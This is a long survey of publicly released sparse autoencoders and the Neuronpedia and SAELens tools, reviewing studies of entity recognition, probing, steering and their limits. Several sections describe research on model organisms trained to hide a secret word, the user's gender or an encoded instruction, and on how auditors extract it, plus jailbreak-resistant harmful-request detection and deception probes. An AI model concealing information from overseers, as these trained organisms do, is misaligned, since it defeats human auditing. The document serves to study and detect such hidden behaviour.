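Most people look at the latents on Neuronpedia, a website where each latent has a page called a dashboard. The dashboard shows the latent's label, how often it fires, the texts on which it fires most strongly, and the output tokens it makes more likely. Visitors can type in their own text to see whether the latent responds, search for latents by the meaning of their labels, or enter a sentence and get a list of the latents it activates most. In late 2026, Neuronpedia had more than 50 million latents and other directions to search.

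A researcher who suspects that Gemma 2 has a latent for fraudulent emails can search for that phrase, open the most promising results, paste in a few legitimate and fraudulent emails, and steer the model with the best latent, all in a browser. If the latent fires on any mention of money, they will find out in ten minutes without renting a graphics card. To test thousands of emails systematically, they can call the same functions through the site's API or download the weights.

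Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. At first it was a game in which players competed to explain neurons. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and began hosting SAEs for researchers.

In March 2025 he published the site's code and over four terabytes of its data, including more than 50 million labels and 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own SAEs. If Neuronpedia closed, its users could rebuild what they need, which was not possible with Goodfire's API. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) used labels from that API for its experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, and anyone repeating them now would probably have to use Neuronpedia's different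 labels.

### Who maintains the tools

Both SAELens and Neuronpedia depend on Decode Research. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lists Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, as the site's main contributor and Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor, which receives donations on the project's behalf. SAELens credits Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, who also trained several of the SAEs on the site.

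The money comes from grants and donations. Lin's first donors gave him $2,500 through Manifund. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, then paid for a year, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. At the time, Lin was the full-time engineer, designer and product manager, and Bloom helped set the direction. Later supporters include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that made Gemma Scope, also donated to SAELens and related projects, according to Manifund.

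Google DeepMind and Anthropic both rely on this small group to make their releases accessible. Decode Research built the Gemma Scope demo with Google and the graph viewer for Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing tool. The tool's Gemma graphs are based on Gemma Scope's transcoders, according to Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing*. Google paid to train the transcoders, Anthropic's fellows wrote software that uses them, and anyone can now draw a graph for their own prompt on the site. This saves an independent researcher a great deal, because they would otherwise need a transcoder at every layer before starting.

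The grants could end, and the group's interests are already widening. The 2026 posts in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* still announce new SAEs, but many cover other methods, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. The older suites will probably stay online, since hosting them costs much less than creating them. It is less certain that anyone will keep fixing loaders and replacing old labels.

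### Which names a model recognises

McDougall and colleagues credit the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on secrets a model knows, and on training safer models. The clearest example for hallucination is *Do I Know This Entity* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether a model represents that it recognises a name, and whether this affects whether it answers a question or refuses.

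They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about them. If the model got at least two facts right about an entity, they counted it as known, and if it got everything wrong, as unknown. They dropped the cases in between. Then they ran the Gemma Scope SAEs on the last token of each name at every layer and scored each latent:

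s = (share of unknown entities on which it fires) − (share of known entities on which it fires)

The same score with the sign reversed finds latents for known entities. The team ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types, to find ones that work for all of them. For example, a latent that fires on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85 for players. If it fires on 40% of unknown cities and 30% of known ones, its overall score is at most 0.10, and a latent that scores 0.6 on every type ranks above it. The team also removed latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

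The latents that best separated real names from invented ones were in the middle layers. On Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on invented names such as Wilson Brown, given as a basketball player, and another on real ones such as LeBron James. The scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The team didn't know in advance where to look, so it needed SAEs at every layer. Even with the narrowest SAEs in the suite, the search covers about 426,000 latents in the 2B model and 688,000 in the 9B model.

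Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents influence the model by asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities while steering it with each latent. Strengthening the latent for unknown entities made the model refuse almost every question. Strengthening the one for known entities slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown. They also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

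The team added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream's normal length, which is enough to disturb a model in many ways. They also tested random latents at the same strength as a control, so the near-total refusal isn't just a sign of damage. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the team repeated the work with Llama Scope. The latents came from SAEs trained on the base model but controlled refusals in the chat model, which also supports using base-model SAEs on chat models.

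Ferrando and colleagues also explained part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads in later layers read it from the last token of the name. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-entity latent made these heads pay less attention to the name, even when the model knew the entity. Strengthening the known-entity latent had the opposite effect. This explains how the unknown-entity latent could prevent the model from recalling what it knows. Testing this required both the SAEs and the model's weights.

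Gemma Scope did not fully cover the final experiment, which looked for latents in a chat model that predict wrong answers before the model gives them. The suite has no SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so for its main result the team used an SAE that Joseph Bloom had published for the first-generation Gemma 2B. One latent, which fires on text about undisclosed or unknown information, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2. AUROC is the probability that the latent ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The latent did better than chance, but its signal is too weak to rely on for individual answers.

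Training the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs at every residual-stream layer of both models would take about 2,700 A100 hours with the 4 billion tokens Google used for each, or about 33 hours with 50 million. A graduate student could manage 33 hours, but the evidence that such short runs may suffice dates from 2026, so Ferrando and colleagues would have had little reason to trust one in 2024.

### Finding a secret word

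In two studies, Cywiński and his collaborators trained language models to keep a secret and then tried to get it out of them. Researchers train such model organisms to misbehave in a known way, so they can check whether a method finds the right answer.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of the Gemma 2 9B chat model to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word and never says it, even when a player guesses correctly. That word appears nowhere in its training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

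The SAE method takes a Gemma Scope SAE of width 16K at layer 32, runs it on the model's hints, and picks the latents with the highest average strength. For the copy whose word was "smile", latent 9936 was active on many tokens of the hints. The alternative was the logit lens, which converts an activation in a middle layer directly into a prediction of the next word. The researchers gave each method ten prompts and counted the models for which it found the word at least once:

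| Method | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| SAE, one guess per prompt | 35% |
| Logit lens, one guess per prompt | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses per prompt | 55% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per prompt | 75% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |

Using the SAE, the researchers found the word for 11 of the 20 models with five guesses per prompt, which is much better than asking for it. They suggest that the logit lens did better because it outputs single words, as the secrets were. They also point out that having a model guess from hints would not work against a model that gives none.

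Their second study, published in October 2025, used harder secrets and a larger model:

| Secret | Trained model | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| A word the model hints at | Gemma 2 9B chat | Gemma Scope, layer 32 |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B chat | Gemma Scope, layer 23 |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B chat | Goodfire's, layer 50 |

Here, a smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. For each secret, the researchers measured how much its success improved when they gave it the output of one method. A latent that fires constantly is unlikely to reveal much, so they ranked the SAE's latents by

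score = average strength × ln(1/d)

where d is the share of all tokens on which the latent fires. A latent with an average strength of 4 that fires on half of all tokens scores 4 × 0.69 = 2.8. One with a strength of 2 that fires on one token in 10,000 scores 2 × 9.2 = 18.4, and goes to the auditor first. Neuronpedia already had these frequencies for the Gemma Scope SAEs. For Goodfire's SAE, the team computed them on two million tokens of web text.

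On ordinary prompts, information from the SAEs made the auditor more successful in most settings. The same kind of information from a model without the secret gave little or no help, which is good evidence that the SAE was detecting the secret itself. Lists of words related to a latent worked better than its written label.

Cywiński and colleagues also tried a method that needs no access to the model's internals. They wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. When the auditor had to work from direct questions that the model usually refused, this method succeeded over 90% of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. The SAEs beat the baseline in both cases but did less well than this method. For the secret word, nearly every method failed on such questions.

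An earlier draft reported better results for the internal methods on the secret word. The researchers found that training the model only on the game had left traces of the word throughout its activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared. The models in the May study also learned from the game alone, so its 55% for the SAE and 75% for the logit lens are probably too high.

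The two studies on secrets are only partly independent of Google. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two Google DeepMind researchers who worked on Gemma Scope, co-authored both of them and the entity study. Lieberum and colleagues also thank Ferrando and Obeso for beta testing the suite. The lead authors were students or early-career researchers on the MATS programme. They got results without training a suite of SAEs, but they had advice that an outsider who downloads the weights doesn't get.

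### Uptake and the choice of models

If the releases lower costs, more people should be using SAEs. The best test would be to compare the number of papers that use each suite with the amount of similar work before its release, but the available figures are much rougher. By November 2025, the SAELens code had about 1,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and 196 forks, which are copies made by other developers, according to Decode Research's page. These figures show an active community for a specialised tool, but they don't separate people who load published SAEs from those who train their own, and a star doesn't mean that anyone used the software.

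There is better evidence that the releases influence which models people study. Cywiński and colleagues chose their models from those that already had public SAEs. For Llama 3.3 70B they wanted a middle layer and used layer 50 because it was the only layer with a public SAE. For the Gemma models they could compare layers and pick the most suitable. The entity study switched to an older Gemma model for its main uncertainty result because the preferred chat model had no SAE.

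Studies often use the same few models. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* appeared in July 2026 and used the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. By then, Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, had been out for seven months. One reason to stay with the older models is that researchers can compare a new result with earlier ones at the same layer, sometimes on the same latents.

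Neuronpedia's home page in late 2026 lists 43 models, counting base and chat versions separately. Google's Gemma accounts for 21 of them, Alibaba's Qwen for 12 and Llama for only three. Some are listed for tools other than SAEs, and the list doesn't show which models researchers choose. Still, a newcomer who starts there will most likely work on Gemma or Qwen, and ARENA's exercises, which use Gemma, would also steer newcomers toward it.

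This concentration makes it easier for groups to check each other's findings, as the Llama Scope team had hoped. But a mechanism found in Gemma 2 may not exist in other models. Repeating the work on Llama 3.1 8B, as Ferrando and colleagues did, is an easy way to check when both models have a suite.

Cost is probably no longer the main reason for the concentration. If a short training run is good enough, a researcher can train an SAE for one layer of whichever 8B or 9B model suits the question within a day. But that SAE comes with no labels or dashboards, and there are no earlier papers to compare it against.

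## How the released autoencoders compare with simpler methods

Released SAEs are free to download, but simpler methods are also easy to use. A linear probe needs only labelled examples to train, and a prompt needs no training. Between January and March 2025, several groups compared SAEs with these methods, mainly on Gemma 2, and the simpler methods usually performed better. People who had built Gemma Scope co-wrote three of the four main studies, so hostility towards SAEs does not explain the results.

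### Recognising a concept the researcher already has in mind

Smith and colleagues chose a task that matters to developers, detecting harmful requests even when a jailbreak gets the model to answer. They thought SAEs might do better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses all 3,584 numbers in an activation of Gemma 2 9B, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents might have to rely on relevant concepts instead.

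For training, the team used 4,046 prompts, drawn from harmful requests in the HarmBench collection and harmless ones in Alpaca. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks and made others harmless by changing what the user wants, for example by asking how many words the harmful text contains. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

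At layer 20 of the chat model, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is chance. The best single Gemma Scope latent did much worse, even on the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

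To see what the SAEs were missing, the team trained linear probes on the SAE reconstructions instead of the true activations. AUROC dropped by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so some of the information that helps a probe generalise lies in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Smith and colleagues suspect other causes as well. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and latents for accidental cues may be as easy for a probe to use as latents for harm.

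A reader commenting on the post objected that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when the researcher has clean labels for a concept. The model's notion of harm may differ slightly from the one in the datasets, and an SAE that captured the model's notion would score lower as a result. The reader suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

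Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested far more concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, a sentence is grammatical, or an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope.

Anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some apparent wins. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a method for each task, once from five standard methods and once from those five plus SAE probes. With this procedure, adding SAE probes can lower the test score. If logistic regression, a standard linear probe, scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test, the researcher picks the SAE probe and gets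 a test score 0.02 lower than logistic regression's.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average gain when the training data was cut to as few as two examples, when one class was as rare as 5%, or when up to half of the labels were flipped.

The autoencoders also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, it scored 0.64 and did not fire at all on the French phrase. Karne later found the same weakness in Gemma Scope 2 with Serbian.

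Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. They had taken each latent's highest strength over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. The team tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of its tasks, and the share that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The ordinary probes in this comparison still saw only the last token, though. The team therefore gave them a way to use the whole prompt too:

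score = Σ w_t (x_t · v), with w_t = softmax(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, v is the usual probe direction, and q is a second learned direction that determines how much weight each token gets. With this probe among the options, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers worked hard on the baseline.

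### Prompts, steering vectors and latents

Probes can only detect concepts, but people also want to use SAEs to change a model's behavior. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both uses in *AxBench*, on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote the example texts, and the 144 training examples for each concept cost less than a cent. The detection test included hard cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

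For steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards the concept. A second language model then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a reply with any rating of 0 scores 0. The table gives averages over the four settings.

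| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small set of weights added to the model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction used both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it. The difference of averages is the ordinary kind of steering vector.

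The lowest score above zero is 1, for a reply rated 1 on all three ratings, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one steered reply in six was acceptable on all three. Prompting won 94.5% of its comparisons with the SAE, counting ties as half a win. The difference of averages, the simplest steering vector, won only 58.7%, so the SAE was not far behind it.

The detection results reflect the quality of the labels as much as that of the SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs usually had a latent that tracked the concept, but it was often not the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the concepts could largely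 be identified from the vocabulary of the test texts, and a high score on this test doesn't require much understanding of the model.

Picking the latent that best detects a concept did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that separates two sets of texts may include incidental differences between them, so adding it to the activations does not necessarily push the model towards the concept.

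### Steering with better-chosen latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench undersold SAEs by trusting the automatic labels. They labelled Gemma Scope latents with posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post has the tag. They then scored how well each latent matched each tag:

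F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts the latent catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts it flags. π is the share of posts with the tag, and the researchers set the constant π₀ to 0.001. If 100 of 1,000 posts have the tag, the weight w is 111, so each false alarm counts 111 times. A latent that catches 40 tagged posts with no false alarms scores 0.57, while one that catches 90 with two false alarms scores 0.44. The second latent would have a much higher ordinary F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen found that penalizing false alarms this heavily helped a great deal.

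They kept the 50 best matches per forum, after requiring some evidence that the latent affects the model's output, and steered the 9B chat model at layers 17 and 32. For several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's result for LoRA on this model, roughly 0.6. AxBench's scores for the SAEs were 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting still did better. When they picked latents only by the texts that activate them, steering worked nearly as well, which is good evidence that an accurate label for what activates a latent often describes its effect too.

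The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each latent and believed that AxBench had used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues report in the AxBench paper that they chose it separately for each concept, so the choice of strength probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen got similarly low scores when they repeated the AxBench approach with 100 random Neuronpedia labels.

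Their procedure also starts from the latents and keeps the concepts that match best, whereas a researcher usually starts from a concept, which may have no good latent. The result shows that Gemma Scope contains many latents that steer well, but that Neuronpedia's labels are a poor way to find them. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and see it mainly as a way to check whether a label is right.

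### Better training, and what the usual scores miss

If labels account for some of the failures, training methods may account for others. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to see which design does best on Gemma 2 2B, and also ran the benchmark on Gemma Scope. Two of the eight tests show what they were looking for beyond reconstruction:

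- In one test, they move latent strengths from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". A good SAE lets them make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French.
- In another, they start with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. They switch off a few latents for gender and measure how much better the classifier gets at professions.

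Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good results on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs, the design Google later chose for Gemma Scope 2, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the best alternatives at the same L0. But at L0s of about 40 to 200, they did best on five of the eight measures, by 30% to 40% on some of them. Most other designs got worse at keeping concepts apart as the SAEs got wider.

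This is the best evidence that better training fixes some of the flaws, but the advantage in removing unwanted correlations did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on their probing tasks and found only a slight upward trend for newer ones, which was not statistically significant. Simpler baselines also beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept these tasks so that the benchmark would cover a wide range of criteria. In the Paris test, for instance, a method trained with labelled examples scored 0.87, which they use as the target for SAEs.

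Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope came out after all four of these studies. Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka training and chat versions address two of the weaknesses that the studies found in the first Gemma Scope, but the results above don't measure how much they help. Jørgensen and Hansen, writing in 2026, still used the 2024 suite.

A more basic worry is that SAEs may not find the model's features. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses synthetic data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

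An SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without finding the true features. Suppose the true features lie along (1,0) and (0,1). An SAE with latents along (0.6,0.8), (0.8,−0.6) and the two opposite directions can reconstruct every point in the plane, yet none of its latents matches a true feature. Sparsity is supposed to rule out such solutions, but in this experiment it mostly did not.

Label scores don't settle the matter either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs trained on a normal model and SAEs trained on one with random weights. A likely reason is that even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the same word. An SAE can learn a latent for "Paris" from those activations, and the label "Paris" will then score well. So a good label score on Neuronpedia shows that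 a latent responds to something recognisable in the text, but that may be due to the text alone and not to anything the model learned.

### How much depends on the random start

SAEs also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131K latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their latents. They saw the same problem in three models and several SAE designs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, the type used in both Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope.

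Delisle and Tan's figure for Gemma 2 was much higher, at about three quarters, but they counted only the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions. The two results are consistent if influential latents tend to reappear and the many weaker ones mostly don't. Researchers have more reason to doubt an argument based on a rare, weak latent than one based on a latent with a strong effect.

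This problem is easy to miss with a shared suite, because everyone who downloads the same SAE gets the same latents. If two groups study latent 9,936 of a Gemma Scope SAE and agree about it, their agreement is not evidence that another training run would have produced that latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

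### Concepts that nobody thought to label

All the tests that SAEs lost began with a concept a person had named. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued for a different use in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites.

Some of the best evidence that SAEs can help find flaws in datasets comes from groups that reported negative results. Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One seemed to fire on question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's score of 0.999 depends partly on what they had learned from the SAE. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes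 alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent of a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents seemed to fire on bad grammar, and where it didn't match the dataset's label, the label was often wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On these mislabelled sentences, the single latent did better than logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels. Another latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

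In both cases the team later got the same insight from logistic regression. One classifier had also flagged the mislabelled sentences, and the other responded most to punctuation when the team ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. This weakens the claim that only an SAE could have found these faults. But the team ran those checks after finding the faults with the SAE, and a researcher who doesn't suspect anything has less reason to run them. An SAE also splits a difference between two sets of texts into many latents, while a classifier gives only one direction.

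Using an SAE to find faults in a dataset doesn't require one for the model under study, because the faults are in the data. Smith and colleagues suggest running a dataset through Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope before using it to train a probe on a larger model. This may be one of the most practical uses of the released SAEs for researchers who can't afford SAEs for the larger model.

### Auditing, and problems without clean data

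Auditors look for behaviour that a model hides, so they often don't know in advance which concept to look for. The secret-keeping experiments of Cywiński and colleagues are the clearest test of released SAEs on this task. The SAEs were useful but seldom the best tool.

Sam Marks of Anthropic describes a similar result from his group's auditing game, in which investigators had to find out what was wrong with a model. SAEs at first looked like the best technique, but semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning, turned out to be a good baseline. Semantic search needs the training data, though, and Google and Alibaba keep the pretraining data of Gemma and Qwen private. An outside researcher auditing those models can use the released SAEs but can't search the pretraining data.

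Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from another kind of problem, where the concept is known but nobody can collect data that isolates it. He puts only about 35% of the expected value on discovering problems nobody anticipated. His example is the classifier that guesses professions partly from gender. Suppose every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man. The data then doesn't determine whether a probe should learn gender or profession. A researcher with an SAE can read the latents' labels and remove the latents about gender, without labelled examples that separate the two concepts.

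A much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the texts, later did well on this task too. This made Marks less sure that the SAE method will work on harder cases, but Marks did not think it refuted the argument. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could put it into collecting better data instead. They disagree about how often the missing data is impossible to get rather than just hard to get, which the benchmarks don't measure.

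### Whether to keep working on SAEs

Google DeepMind decided to slow its SAE research for several reasons besides the harmful-intent test. Nanda wrote in the same discussion that he had also considered failed attempts at practical tasks, known flaws such as feature absorption and missing features, and successes that seemed contrived or limited to discovery. He argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be this hard to find good uses for them. Smith and colleagues also cite work by others, including an Apollo Research study in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

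Marks accepted most of this but objected to the weight placed on sparse probing. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better, because restricting a classifier to a few concepts doesn't necessarily improve it. He would count such a failure against the hope that interpretability helps with classification, and only slightly against SAEs. He agreed that flaws in the SAEs themselves, such as poor reconstruction, should lower people's opinion of the method.

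The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Smith and colleagues want less work on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They find Matryoshka training encouraging because it reduced a flaw that had been diagnosed. They would also welcome SAEs that need much less compute, even at some loss of quality. At the time, they planned to study models trained to deceive, reasoning models, and differences between related models.

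A DeepMind researcher in the discussion pointed out that SAEs have a large up-front cost, and that other ways of generating hypotheses may work as well without it. This argument has less force for an independent researcher than for a laboratory, because SAEs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen have already been trained and released. The independent researcher only has to compare an hour spent reading latents with an hour spent reading the model's outputs, and that comparison is much more favorable to SAEs.

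### Other released tools

Wu and colleagues published alternatives to SAEs along with AxBench. They wrote training examples for all 16,000 or so concepts on Neuronpedia's list for a Gemma Scope SAE, and released directions for each concept, found with ReFT-r1 and with the difference of averages. These directions form a dictionary about as large as an SAE, and the concept for each entry is known. Anyone can add a concept without retraining the rest, whereas a researcher who finds no latent for a concept in an SAE would have to train another SAE, which might not have one either.

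Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an activation in words, so a reader doesn't have to work through a list of latents or trust separate labels. But a fluent description can still be wrong about what the model is doing. Researchers would need to check it much as they check a latent, by changing the activation and seeing whether the model behaves as the description would lead them to expect.

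The supervised dictionaries from AxBench work better for detecting or steering towards a concept on the benchmark's list. But that list came from Gemma Scope's latents, because the supervised methods need the concepts to be supplied. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the two approaches as complementary.

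## Model sizes and behaviours the releases do not reach

Most of the studies described so far used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, for which released SAEs cover every layer. Larger models have far fewer SAEs. Released SAEs may also be of little use for studying some behaviours that matter to safety researchers, such as deception and long autonomous work.

### Coverage by model size

In the table, "three sites" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

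| Model | Parameters | Layers with a released SAE | Positions | Base or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | every layer | three sites, plus transcoders | both |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2 and 9 billion | every layer | three sites | base; 9B chat at three layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | every layer | three sites, plus transcoders | base |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | every layer | residual stream | reasoning model |
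| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, dense | 1.7 to 27 billion | every layer | residual stream | base; 27B chat |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion (mixture of experts) | at least five | residual stream | chat |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 3 of 46 | residual stream | base |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, mixture of experts | 30 and 35 billion | every layer | residual stream | base |
| Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | one each | residual stream | Olmo base, Qwen chat |
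| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 1 of 80 | residual stream | chat |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | one | residual stream | reasoning model |

Among dense models, the company suites that cover every layer stop at 27 billion parameters. Light of Baldr's SAEs for Gemma 4 31B go slightly further. The two mixture-of-experts models in *Qwen-Scope* are larger by total parameter count, but they use only about 3 billion parameters per token. Above 35 billion parameters, the only releases in the table are Goodfire's single-layer SAEs.

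Researchers have trained SAEs on every layer of a 70B model at least once. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes a set for Llama 3.1 70B in which each SAE has 8,192 latents, the same as the dimension of the model's activations. If the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, an SAE that narrow cannot have a separate latent for each one. Neuronpedia does not list this set.

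A full suite for a 70B model would be expensive, but a company could afford it. If each SAE were 16 times as wide as the activation, as in Alibaba's dense suites, it would have about 2.1 billion weights, and 80 of them would have 172 billion. By the estimate used earlier for Qwen-Scope, training them on half a billion tokens would take about 8,400 A100 hours, roughly three times the compute needed for one set for Qwen3.5-27B.

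The limit on model size probably has more to do with who trains the suites. Google DeepMind and Alibaba mostly covered their own models, and Google's largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia lists no SAEs from Meta, which makes Llama, or from DeepSeek.

### How much memory the models need

A researcher with an SAE for a large model still has to run the model. The memory for its weights is

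memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The 70 billion parameters of Llama 3.3 70B take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the 671 billion parameters of R1 take 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 284 GB | 142 GB |
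| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |

These figures don't include the memory for the text being processed, which grows with the text's length. The SAE itself adds little memory. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has about a billion weights, which take up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Individuals can still work with a 70B model. For *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits on one rented Nvidia H200, which has about 141 gigabytes of memory. The whole study took about 40 GPU hours. R1 at 8 bits would need at least five of these cards.

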